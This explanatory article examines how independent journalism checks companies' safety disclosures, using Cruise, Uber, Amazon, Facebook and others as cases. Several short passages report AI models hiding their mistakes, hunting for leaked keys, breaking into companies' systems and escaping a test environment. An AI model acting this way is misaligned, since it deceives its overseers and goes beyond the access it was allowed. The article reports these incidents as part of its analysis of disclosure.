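# Independent Journalism as a Check on Technology Companies' Safety Disclosures

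## What does independent journalism check when a company reports on its own safety?

Technology companies choose what to include when they report on the safety of their own products. Independent journalism is one of several outside checks on those reports. It is done by journalists whom the company does not pay, at outlets it does not own, and they do not need its approval to publish. They compare the company's public statements with what they learn from documents, officials, staff and injured people, and they publish any discrepancies.

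On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise wrote on X that its car had "braked aggressively to minimise the impact", and Silicon Republic's *Cruise robotaxi pins down US hit-and-run victim* reprinted those words. The post did not mention that the car then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

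Cruise's communications staff did not know about the dragging when they wrote the post, but they knew by breakfast. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024), found that senior leaders discussed the dragging at a 6:45 a.m. meeting on 3 October and chose not to change the public statement. The communications team kept telling reporters well into that afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". CNBC, ABC News and Engadget all ran versions of the line. Forbes was apparently the first outlet to report the dragging, on 6 October, citing Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

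### What counts as a safety disclosure

A safety disclosure is a company's public statement about risks, testing or incidents involving its products or operations. Some are long and planned, such as Cruise's safety report for 2022, while others are a spokesperson's two-line reply. Statements to the press also include "background" lines, which reporters can use without attributing them to a named person, such as Cruise's "complete stop" sentence.

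An incident notice discloses one or more specific events. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed six incidents. Its models had concealed mistakes, searched for leaked access keys and uploaded files to public websites. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the earliest dated from October 2025.

AI developers have added two forms of safety disclosure of their own. One is the system card, a document published with a new model that describes its performance, its limits and the dangers the developer found in testing. At the White House in July 2023, several leading developers promised to publish such reports for their most powerful releases. Developers have been inconsistent in publishing them. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that Grok 4 had no card at all and that Google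 and OpenAI had both released models before their cards. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results.

Even a full card may cover less than the product does, so it needs careful reading. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* gives the example of GPT-5, which was a set of models with a router that chose between them. OpenAI's card concentrated its evaluations on particular models in the set. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* reports that Google divided its safety claims for Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. A reporter would need to read all three to see the full claims.

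The other form is the safety framework, a set of rules a developer makes for itself about which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Developers rewrite these documents. In mid-2026, *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* found Anthropic's at version 3.3 and Google DeepMind's at 3.1. A reporter checks a system card by finding the results of the tests it describes. Because a framework is a promise, checking it means watching what the company does later and knowing which version was in force at the time.

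### Four ways to mislead

A safety disclosure is misleading if it leaves readers with a false belief, whether through a false statement, an omission, a selectively chosen figure or a delay. The examples here are invented.

- False statement: a scooter maker announces that none of its batteries has ever caught fire, when three have.
- Omission: a drone company reports that its aircraft landed under control after losing a rotor, and leaves out that it landed on a cyclist.
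- Selective figure: an AI developer advertises that its chatbot refused 99% of dangerous requests, a rate it measured only in English, when the rate in other languages was 60%.
- Delay: a developer learns in March that its model broke into a hospital's computers, and tells the public in September, after selling the model to other hospitals.

Real cases are not always so easy to classify. Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's "complete stop" line inaccurate. But prosecutors said in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car did stop after running the woman over, then drove on to reach the side of the road. By their account, the line accurately described the stop but left out what the car did next. Readers came away with the same false belief either way, so the definition is based on what readers were led to believe.

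The definition also does not require an intention to deceive. Cruise's staff did not know the "complete stop" line was misleading when they drafted it at 12:16 a.m., but by noon the people repeating it did. How much blame follows is a separate question, on which accounts differ. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the uncorrected statement had become a "lie by omission" and that at some point the misleading of the public became intentional. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different audiences.

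Delay is the hardest of the four to establish because someone has to decide when a notice is late. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the AI industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI has set its own timelines, and its staff decide which one applies to each case. The company allows six business days for incidents that are ready to publish, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases that involve other companies.

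### Testing for independence

Whether reporting is independent of a company depends on who owns the outlet, who pays it, who grants the reporter access, and who approves the text. An outlet is not independent if the company owns it, pays it, or must give permission before it prints, however critical its coverage sounds. Access is a matter of degree, because nearly every reporter takes some facts from the company. It is more useful to ask how many of the important facts came from other sources.

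At an embargoed briefing, a company shows reporters its news early, and they agree not to publish it until a set time. The resulting stories count as independent because the company does not own or pay the outlets or see the stories before publication. But the company chooses which reporters attend and when they can publish. If it also bars them from showing the material to outside experts before then, the first day's coverage will rely on the company's own account.

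An independent reporter is free to contradict a company but may lack the facts to do so. On 3 October, Cruise showed a 21-second video to CBS News, SFGate and other outlets separately, over a shared screen, and withheld the full recording when reporters asked for it. These newsrooms would qualify as independent on ownership, pay and approval, but they could not see the car dragging the pedestrian because the video ended at the moment of impact.

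A reporter whom a company invites inside for some weeks depends on it almost entirely for access, but she can still be independent if she may publish what she saw without the company's approval of the text. The company may ask to check quotations for accuracy, since she still decides what to publish. If it has the right to strike out passages, the piece fails the approval test even if the company never uses that right, because readers cannot know what she left out because she expected the company to remove it.

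A newsletter that depends on grants from a foundation with strong views on AI passes all four tests of independence from an AI developer, provided that the foundation holds no stake in that developer and takes no money from it. But it may fail the same tests of independence from the foundation. A funder convinced that AI is very dangerous may welcome alarming stories, and one that wants faster development may welcome reassuring ones. Independence is always from someone in particular, so readers need to know who funds the newsletter and whether the funder sees drafts.

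### Who else does the checking

Journalists share the work of checking companies' safety reports with people who have different powers and obligations. The table shows the typical arrangement, which varies by country and industry.

| | Legal power over the company | Access | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | None | Sources, public records, whatever the company offers | None in law, though publishing is the job |
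| Regulator | Can demand reports, suspend permits and refer cases to prosecutors | Whatever the law lets it demand | Depends on the agency; it may keep filings confidential |
| Auditor | None beyond the contract | Wide, on terms that the client accepts | Usually reports to the client |
| Whistleblower | None | Inside knowledge, often of one team's work | None, and often a duty of confidence |
| Outside researcher | None | The product, and the traces it leaves in public | None in law, though custom favours it |

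The sharpest difference between reporters and regulators is that reporters cannot legally compel a company to answer. Cruise left the dragging out of both its statements to reporters and its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Its head of communications wrote to colleagues that they had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but NHTSA's rules required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the criminal charge that Cruise settled in November 2024 was based on the report to NHTSA. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Public statements can also carry legal risk. California's utilities commission separately accused Cruise of making misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission.

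Auditors and other hired investigators see more than any reporter, but they work for the company. Quinn Emanuel, hired by Cruise and General Motors, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, some of them several times. Smith noticed that its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about General Motors' own, and that the technical appendix was so heavily redacted that even the number of cameras on the car was blacked out.

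Whistleblowers have knowledge that reporters lack, and they can publish it themselves. David Robinson, a former Safety Transparency Lead at OpenAI, did roughly this when he left and criticised the company's safety culture in an essay for The Atlantic, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. A journalist can also compare witnesses' accounts and give the company a chance to respond. Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for a story about unreleased models that had become hard to control, and printed replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Because the staff were anonymous, readers had to rely on Axios to question them.

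Outside researchers work from a product's publicly visible behavior. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reported that Transluce, a research lab, found signs that AI agents had tried and apparently failed to break into the website of Canada's national archive in May and June 2026. The lab could not confidently tie the attempts to OpenAI. Such traces can show that something happened without showing whose system did it, and identifying the system often requires the company's own logs.

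How much these outsiders can find is disputed. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, published in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield supported a bill that would license independent verifiers of AI developers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies had chosen to disclose them that July. Six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. The Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed this. The press can therefore find an undisclosed incident at a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Freedman and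 Hadfield's argument still holds in a narrower form, because no outsider had the job of finding the incident and the public learned of it four months late.

### From finding a fact to changing a company

The Gemini story was an exposure, meaning that an outsider published safety facts the company had withheld or misstated. If Google had published them first, that would have been self-disclosure. A spokesperson said Google had told the authorities about the break-ins, but that did not inform the public. After the story came out, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributed the break-ins to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

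Exposure works as a check only if four things happen in order. First, someone finds the fact, and second, someone publishes it. Third, the company loses something it values because of the publication, such as customers, staff or a permit. Fourth, the company changes what it says or does.

The chain can fail at the start because the company may not know about the problem. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three companies only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement, months after the events. Until then, no employee could have tipped off a reporter. The chain can also fail at the end, when a company responds to a reporter's questions by disclosing less. When Forbes asked Cruise about the dragging, Cruise did not answer the question and changed its standard message to say that it was no longer sharing video with the media.

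Changes that follow a news story may have other causes, as the Cruise case illustrates. Peskin told Forbes, Forbes published, and on 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Over the following months Cruise recalled its software, lost its chief executive and parted with nine other people, many of them senior, as it set out in a blog post. But the department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, so it might well have suspended the permits without the Forbes article. Cruise removed the "complete stop" line from its press material on 13 October, a week after the article, when a communications employee queried it and a company lawyer answered, "I don't think we can say this." Quinn Emanuel's account of that exchange doesn't connect it with Forbes.

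Deterrence differs from correction in that a company changes what it says or does because it expects exposure, not after exposure has happened, so it can occur without a story. Cruise's messages from the morning of 3 October show both deterrence and its absence. Preparing to brief NHTSA, the team chose the full 45-second video over a shorter cut because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". The expectation of coverage had the opposite effect on what Cruise told the press. The head of communications advised against an update to avoid another round of news, and one employee described the leadership as leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

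Corrections are fairly easy to study because researchers can compare the statements made before and after. But the public never sees a misleading sentence that a company decided not to publish. Cruise's choice of video for NHTSA became public only because regulators had already acted against the company and a law firm then read Cruise staff's messages.

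## How do reporters show that a safety disclosure is misleading?

A reporter who suspects that a company has misled the public usually starts with a tip or a document, but neither is enough to publish. She has to show that a record contradicts the company's own statements, then rule out innocent explanations for the difference.

A hypothetical company that makes robot lawnmowers announces that nine customers needed hospital treatment for mower injuries in 2025. A reporter might check the claim in six steps.

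1. She fixes exactly what the company claimed. It said customers, hospital treatment and 2025, so a cut that someone bandaged at home would not contradict it.
2. She obtains a record that somebody made for another purpose. The company's insurer has a list of 140 mower claims, and the clerks who compiled it wanted to settle bills, not to influence the public.
3. She checks that both numbers count the same thing. Of the 140 claims, 85 concern flower beds and garden hoses, 20 date from other years, and 13 describe injuries that customers treated at home. That leaves 22.
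4. She looks for a second source whose knowledge does not come from the first. A former employee who handled complaints remembers about twenty hospital cases and has kept emails about several of them.
5. She puts the finding to the company, with enough detail and time for a proper answer. The company shows her that four of the 22 people were using another firm's mower.
6. She publishes 18 against nine, along with the company's explanation.

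A careless reporter would have compared 140 with nine. Both numbers would have been accurate, but the comparison would have misled readers, which is what she was accusing the company of doing. Most disputes about this kind of reporting arise at the third step.

### Theranos and its blood tests

Theranos, a Californian start-up that much of the press had admired, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In 2015, John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal drew on former employees and documents to report that the company ran only a small part of its tests on its own device and did the rest on other manufacturers' ordinary machines.

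Theranos's claim was fairly simple to compare with the evidence, because each test either ran on the company's device or did not. The company denied the story and blamed disgruntled former employees. Laboratory workers know which machines they used even if they resent the company, though a grudge is a good reason to look for a second source.

Federal inspectors, who unlike reporters could enter the Theranos laboratory, later found serious deficiencies there, and the company withdrew results from its device. A jury eventually convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. It acquitted her on the charges involving patients, although the danger to patients had made the story a matter of safety.

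### Amazon's warehouse injuries

In 2020, Reveal, an American investigative newsroom, quoted and then contradicted two statistical claims by Amazon. An executive had said on television that robots made warehouse jobs safer, and the company had told Business Insider that "we know for a fact that recordable incidents do not increase during peak." The second claim is unusually easy to test because "recordable" has a legal meaning in the United States, where employers must log injuries that meet federal criteria, and "peak" refers to known weeks of the year.

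Reveal's reporter Will Evans explained in WNYC's *Amazon Warehouse Safety on Cyber Monday* that Amazon has to give its injury logs to the government but otherwise keeps them confidential. The federal workplace-safety agency also refused to release the numbers, so Reveal began collecting the records itself, according to the project's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Amazon*. By late 2019 it had them for 23 of Amazon's 110 fulfilment centres. The Hillman Foundation's *Will Evans of Reveal Wins December Sidney for Exposing Sky-High Injury Rates* reports that the rate of serious injury at those centres was more than double the industry average.

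That first comparison had two weak points. It covered only the 23 centres whose records Reveal could get, and they may have been worse than the rest. Comparing Amazon with its industry also assumes that every employer logs injuries equally well. Amazon described its own record-keeping as "diligent", and a diligent employer will look more dangerous than a careless one with the same number of injuries.

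In PBS NewsHour's *Leaked records show Amazon misled public on warehouse safety*, Evans said the 2019 story had led sources to give Reveal four years of weekly injury numbers from more than 150 Amazon centres, along with hundreds of pages of internal safety memos. Reveal could then compare injuries across Amazon's own weeks and warehouses. It reported that injuries rose in the company's busy weeks and were worse in its robotic warehouses than in its other ones. Better record-keeping cannot explain either pattern. Reveal concluded that company officials had "profoundly misled" the public and lawmakers. Amazon denied having misled anyone.

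The weekly numbers are stronger evidence against the claim about peak periods than against the claim about robots. Amazon hires extra staff for the holidays, so peak weeks should be compared with other weeks by injuries per hour worked, but little other adjustment is necessary. Robotic warehouses may differ from the others in their size, their goods or the pace that managers demand. A higher injury rate there is good reason to doubt that robots make the job safer, but it doesn't show how much of the difference the robots cause.

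### Facebook's internal research

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a series based on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. The series challenged the company's statements on two subjects.

Facebook had said publicly that everyone had to follow the same standards, but internal documents described a programme called cross-check, which shielded many celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from normal enforcement. Executives had also publicly played down the risk to teenagers from Instagram, which Facebook owns, but the company's own researchers had found that some teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse.

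The claim and the record about the exemptions both concerned Facebook's own procedures, so there was little room to dispute whether they matched. The research was more open to dispute because it relied on teenagers' own accounts of their feelings, sometimes from small groups, and such accounts cannot show that Instagram caused the harm. Facebook made this point in its reply. It added that many teenagers in the same studies said Instagram helped them, and it released some of the slides with its own annotations.

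Facebook was right about causation, but the Journal did not need to prove it to show that the company had misled people. A company that reassures parents while withholding a worrying result leaves them with a false belief about what it knows, even if later research shows the result was wrong.

After the series, Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and Haugen testified to Congress. The Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its content decisions, criticised the company for not being forthcoming about cross-check.

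### Uber's two counts of sexual assault

Uber, the ride-hailing company, has published three safety reports covering 2017 to 2022. Together they disclosed 12,522 reports of serious sexual assault in the United States, of which 3,824 came from 2019 and 2020 (Fortune, 2022).

In August 2025, Steel (2025) used sealed court records to report in the New York Times article *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* that 400,181 trips in the same six years had led to reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct. That is about 32 times Uber's published figure, or a report almost every eight minutes.

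Uber stopped forcing people with sexual misconduct claims into private arbitration in 2018. Passengers then filed more than 3,000 lawsuits, and Uber had to supply the larger count during that litigation. Steel also based the article on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees.

| | Uber's safety reports | Court records |
|---|---|---|
| Count, 2017–2022 | 12,522 | 400,181 |
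| What Uber counted | Reports of serious sexual assault | Trips with a report of sexual assault or misconduct |
| Categories | Five of 21 | All sexual assault and misconduct |
| Vetting | Audited | Mostly unaudited |
| Frequency over 6.3 billion trips | About 1 in 503,000 | About 1 in 15,700 |

The five published categories are non-consensual penetration, attempted penetration, touching of a sexual body part, and two kinds of non-consensual kissing. The other 16 range from verbal threats of sexual assault and indecent exposure to flirting and staring. Uber said in its second report that it tracked 21 categories and was presenting the five most serious. A careful reader would therefore have known that 12,522 was not the total, but could not have known even roughly how large the total was.

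Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied in the article and in a post on the company's website the same day, *Uber's record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025). In the post, she denied that Uber had hidden 400,000 sexual assaults. She argued that most of the reports described less serious, non-physical incidents, that most were unaudited, that some were false claims by people seeking refunds, and that together they amounted to 0.006% of trips. She told the Times that about 75% were "less serious", such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance.

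Uber has not published the breakdown needed to test the 75% figure, but its rival Lyft has published its own. Lyft uses the same 21 categories, and in May 2026 it published counts on its website for the remaining 16, along with two counts for unspecified incidents. GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, reproduces them. Lyft's figures for 2021 and 2022 are grouped by kind below.

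| Kind of report | Lyft, 2021–2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The five most serious categories | 1,752 | 2% |
| Other unwanted touching, and attempts to touch or kiss | 6,720 | 9% |
| Indecent exposure, soliciting, threats, indecent images | 10,701 | 14% |
| Unspecified | 322 | Under 1% |
| Comments, personal questions, gestures, flirting, staring | 57,950 | 75% |
| Total | 77,445 | 100% |

Three quarters of Lyft's reports fall into the mildest group, which makes Nilles's figure for Uber plausible but doesn't confirm it. But a quarter of Uber's 400,181 trips is still about 100,000. If Uber published 12,522 of those, it left out roughly 87,500 reports that it considered more serious than flirting. At Lyft, the equivalent group included 3,673 reports of masturbation or indecent exposure and 136 verbal threats of sexual assault, which are also "non-physical" but which few passengers would call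 minor.

Nilles's point about auditing is fair, since nobody outside Uber knows how many of the 400,181 reports were false or in the wrong category. But Uber would have to throw out about seven in eight of the more serious reports to get down to 12,522. Uber employees also acknowledged internally that passengers and drivers probably under-report assaults, out of fear or shame, or because the driver knows where the passenger lives.

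Uber says it publishes the five categories because they are the least subjective. Greater subjectivity may justify attaching a warning to the other categories, but Lyft's decision suggests that it is a weak reason to withhold them.

The argument that incidents are rare is consistent with the Times's reporting, because "every eight minutes" and "0.006% of trips" describe the same 400,181 trips. The court records are also consistent with Uber's longstanding claim that 99.9% of trips end without an incident. But that claim is so loose that it would hold even if Uber's record were much worse, since 0.1% of 6.3 billion trips is 6.3 million, nearly sixteen times the court figure.

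One of Nilles's own figures needs the same care. In her post, she put "the most serious reports" at 1 in 5 million trips, or about 1,260 in 6.3 billion trips. But she also described the five published categories as the most serious, and those contain 12,522 reports, or about 1 in 503,000 trips. She presumably meant only rape in the first case. A reader who missed the change in meaning would think the assaults in Uber's reports were about a tenth as common as they were.

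An average over all trips is also a poor guide to the risk of any particular trip. Uber's internal research found that assaults typically happened late at night and at weekends, with pickups near bars, and that drunk passengers were especially vulnerable. Executives left such patterns out of the safety reports. One presentation warned that publishing the day and time trends could have "serious business implications". Nilles told the Times that the company had not wanted to frighten people into driving drunk or leave them stranded. That concern is reasonable, but it is unrelated to the quality of the data, and the reports left out the facts most useful to someone deciding how to get home from a bar.

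Uber's objection therefore refutes the claim that the company hid 400,000 sexual assaults, but Steel did not make that claim. She wrote of "sexual assault and sexual misconduct" and included the 75% figure in her article, so readers could discount the larger number. The objection also shows that the ratio of 32 to one is a poor measure of how much Uber concealed. It does not refute the narrower finding that Uber published a selective figure and gave the public no way to learn of tens of thousands of other reports that Uber itself did not consider minor.

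Such distinctions are easily lost when others repeat a story. A year later, Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem* dated Uber's disclosure of the 12,522 reports to 2025, although the number came from safety reports Uber had published before the Times wrote about them.

### What followed the Uber story

Politicians and investors took up the Times's figures. In September 2025 a House subcommittee asked Uber for a briefing on how it prevents and reports assaults (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Seeks Information from Uber on Safety Protocols to Prevent Sexual Assault*, 2025). In January 2026 Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan quoted the count of 400,181 in a letter to Uber's chief executive, and was careful to write "sexual assault or misconduct" (Dingell, 2026).

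*Uber Faces Growing Pressure Over Sexual Assault Record* (Steel, 2026) described two more initiatives that cited the newspaper's reporting. New York State's comptroller was leading a shareholder proposal for a report on how Uber's board oversees passenger safety, and a proposed ballot measure in California would require ride-hailing companies to publish monthly figures on sexual misconduct. Uber, which was promoting its own measure to limit trial lawyers' fees, called the California proposal retaliation by those lawyers. Shareholders sued Uber's board that June (Claims Journal, *Uber Board Sued Over Alleged 'Serial' Compliance Failures, Sex Abuse Suits*, 2026), and three pension funds filed another suit in July.

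Juries have reached mixed verdicts on Uber's responsibility for assaults. A California jury cleared the company in September 2025. In February 2026, an Arizona jury awarded $8.5 million to a woman who said her driver had raped her, as Grantham-Philips and Golden (2026) reported in *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable*. Hers was the first of the federal cases to reach trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026), the Arizona jury treated the driver as Uber's apparent agent but rejected the claim that Uber's safety standards were negligent. Neither jury had to decide whether Uber's safety reports misled anyone.

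Uber's own disclosures had hardly changed a year after the Times article. When GAO asked for assault figures for 2023 to 2025, Uber declined to go beyond its public reports, saying it needed to verify the data first. It said its next safety report would appear by the end of 2026. Lyft expanded its disclosures nine months after the article, but GAO does not say why, so the article may or may not have prompted the change.

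Official records could make this kind of checking much easier. California's ride-hailing regulator collects safety reports from Uber and Lyft, and in August 2025 it voted to release them. *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't* (Rosenfeld, 2026) found that it still had not released them by the following June. *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data* (Rosenfeld, 2026) reports that a local transportation leader renewed calls for the data in October.

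### How often does the press detect wrongdoing first?

Famous investigations show that journalists can uncover misleading disclosures, but not how often they do, because people don't remember the ones that reporters missed. Researchers have tried to measure this rate for corporate fraud, where court and regulatory records provide a list of cases.

In *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006), the accounting scholar Gregory Miller examined companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of accounting fraud. He searched for articles that had raised the problem before the company or the SEC made it public, and found them in a minority of the cases. All of these articles alerted the public, but journalists had detected the fraud themselves only in those that contained original investigation. The others passed on the suspicions of analysts, auditors or people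 who were suing the company.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined reported frauds at large American companies and identified who had revealed each one. Employees, journalists and industry regulators all played a substantial part, and no single group dominated. The bodies that investors usually count on, such as auditors and the SEC, did less than their formal duties would suggest.

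Dividing the credit this way takes some judgement. Haugen copied Facebook's documents and the Journal's reporters published them, so a researcher could reasonably credit either an employee or the press. Counting only one of them as the detector understates how much each needs the other, because a reporter may have nothing to print without the documents, and an employee who tells only her manager does not inform the public.

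Both studies also include only frauds that somebody detected, a limit that better counting cannot remove. If companies commit 100 frauds, 40 come to light, and journalists reveal 10 of those, the press has revealed a quarter of the known frauds but a tenth of all frauds. Researchers can calculate only the first share because they don't know how many frauds went undetected.

Miller's sample also leaves out frauds that the SEC never acted on. If a newspaper exposes one of these, the sample doesn't count it, which makes the press look less effective than it is. Leaving out undetected frauds has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

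It is also unclear how well the results apply to safety. Auditors, analysts and investors who bet on falling share prices all have reasons to study a company's accounts, but far fewer outsiders examine its injury logs. With less competition, journalists may uncover a larger share of misleading safety disclosures than of accounting frauds. But they may also miss more misleading safety disclosures, because listed companies must publish their accounts, while Uber's total for sexual misconduct came out only because its passengers went to court.

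## Why would the prospect of exposure change what a company discloses?

Journalists miss many misleading disclosures, so if they keep companies honest in general, they must do it mostly by making companies expect exposure. In economists' models, that expectation can make companies more open, but it can also give them a reason to stop looking for problems.

### Silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies will reveal even unflattering facts without anyone forcing them to. Economists call the process "unravelling", and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how it works. The company with the best news discloses it. Customers then think less of the companies that stay silent, so the company with the next-best news discloses too, and this continues until they have all disclosed.

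Suppose five makers of electric bicycles have had one, two, three, four and five battery fires per 10,000 bikes. Buyers know these rates but not which maker has which, so they assume each has had three. The maker with one fire publishes its figure. The average among the silent makers is now 3.5, so the maker with two fires gains by publishing. The makers with three and four then publish in turn for the same reason. Once only the worst maker is silent, buyers can work out that it has had five fires.

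The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can trust the published figures, and that they know every maker has a figure to publish. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that without that knowledge, some makers with bad figures can benefit from staying silent. Suppose there are ten makers, two at each fire rate from one to five, and only one in each pair has counted its fires. The five that haven't counted have nothing to publish and cannot prove it. The makers that counted one, two or three fires still publish, but those that counted four and five stay silent. The seven silent makers average about 3.4 fires, so the two hiding bad figures look better than they are. Buyers may suspect that some of the silent makers are hiding bad figures, but they can't tell which ones.

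Outsiders often cannot tell what a frontier AI developer's silence means. Before Anthropic reviewed its records, its silence about break-ins could have meant that there were none, that it had not looked, or that it was hiding them. A reporter with a source inside the company can sometimes find out which explanation is right, so staying silent to hide a problem becomes riskier.

A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. A long list of incidents may seem candid to one customer and alarming to another.

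### When does concealment pay?

A simple rule illustrates how the risk of exposure affects a company's decision. It does not describe any real company's accounts.

Suppose a company knows something damaging about its product, and disclosing it would cost L, perhaps in lost sales. If the company conceals it, it loses nothing unless a reporter exposes it, in which case it loses L plus a further amount C for having hidden it. If the probability of exposure is p, concealment costs p × (L + C) on average, so disclosure is the better choice when p is greater than L/(L + C).

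If L = 100, a company with C = 150 has a threshold of 0.4, and a company with C = 25 has a threshold of 0.8. A press that exposed half of all hidden problems would therefore persuade the first company to disclose but not the second. If nobody minded the concealment itself, C would be zero, and only certain exposure would be enough to persuade a company to disclose.

Reporters can raise the probability of exposure, p, by investigating more, but they have less control over C, the harm that exposure does to the company. C depends on how courts, customers and employees react to the concealment. Experimenters have tried to measure part of it by comparing trust in companies that confess with trust in companies that others expose.

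Delay weakens the threat of exposure. If executives give a loss two years away half the weight of a loss today, the first threshold doubles to 0.8 and the second to 1.6, which cannot be met because no probability exceeds 1. Executives who expect to have left by the time a story appears may give the loss even less weight.

Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that better detection and heavier penalties can reduce disclosure rather than increase it. In this model, a seller may have a private estimate of an asset's value. If the seller doesn't disclose it, a "fact finder", who could be a reporter, may discover the estimate after the sale. The seller must then pay the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment.

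Say the asset would sell for 60 if the seller published the estimate and 80 if the seller kept quiet. With an even chance of having to repay the extra 20, the seller still gets 70 on average by keeping quiet. Damages of this kind make disclosure the better choice only if the expected payment exceeds the overpayment. They also make buyers willing to pay a silent seller more, because the buyers may get some money back, so the seller discloses less often.

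This result depends on the buyers receiving the damages. When a newspaper reports that a bicycle battery may catch fire, the maker loses sales, but cyclists who already own the battery aren't compensated. Dye's result is therefore a weak objection to relying on reputation, though it matters more where a news story leads to compensation claims.

### A model of developers, users and the media

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, asked whether media coverage could make AI developers choose safety without government help. Their model covers product safety rather than disclosure, but the media's role in it is to tell users which developers are safe, so the incentives for disclosure are similar.

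Each round pairs one developer with one user. The developer can make its product safe at a cost of s, and it earns b if the user adopts the product. The user gains g from adopting a safe product and loses a larger amount, h, from adopting an unsafe one. She can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow the advice of one of two kinds of media. Reliable media investigate developers and are right with probability q, but following them costs her m. Unreliable media are free, and their advice is no better than a coin toss.

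| Developer | User | User's average payoff | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Adopts nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Adopts everything | −h | b |
| Unsafe | Follows unreliable media | −0.5h | 0.5b |
| Unsafe | Follows reliable media | −(1 − q)h − m | (1 − q)b |
| Safe | Adopts nothing | 0 | −s |
| Safe | Adopts everything | g | b − s |
| Safe | Follows unreliable media | 0.5g | 0.5b − s |
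| Safe | Follows reliable media | qg − m | qb − s |

Suppose every user follows reliable media. A safe developer earns qb − s on average, while an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b, from users whom the media wrongly reassure. The safe developer earns more if qb − s > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to (2q − 1)b > s.

If b is 10 and s is 4, the media must be right more than 70% of the time for a safe developer to earn more than an unsafe one. Media that were right 65% of the time would do better than chance, but a safe developer would earn 2.5 and an unsafe one 3.5.

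Users who don't follow reliable media treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so they give developers no reason to be safe. If only a share f of users follow reliable media, a developer gains from being safe when f(2q − 1)b > s. With the same benefit b and cost s as before, and media that are right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), f has to be more than half.

However, users lose interest in reliable media when developers behave well. Suppose a safe product benefits a user by 4 (g), an unsafe one harms her by 8 (h), and reliable media cost her 1 (m) and are again right 90% of the time. If every developer is safe, a user who adopts everything gets 4. A user who follows reliable media gets only 2.6, because she pays for the reporting and it wrongly warns her off one good product in ten. Following reliable media is better only when more than about 18% of developers are unsafe.

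Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found a cycle in simulations where users and developers gradually copy strategies that do better than average. Reliable media attract followers, which makes developers safer. Once developers are safer, users stop relying on the media and start adopting everything. Unsafe developers then take advantage of them, and reliable media become worth paying for again. The model never settles into a state where everyone cooperates.

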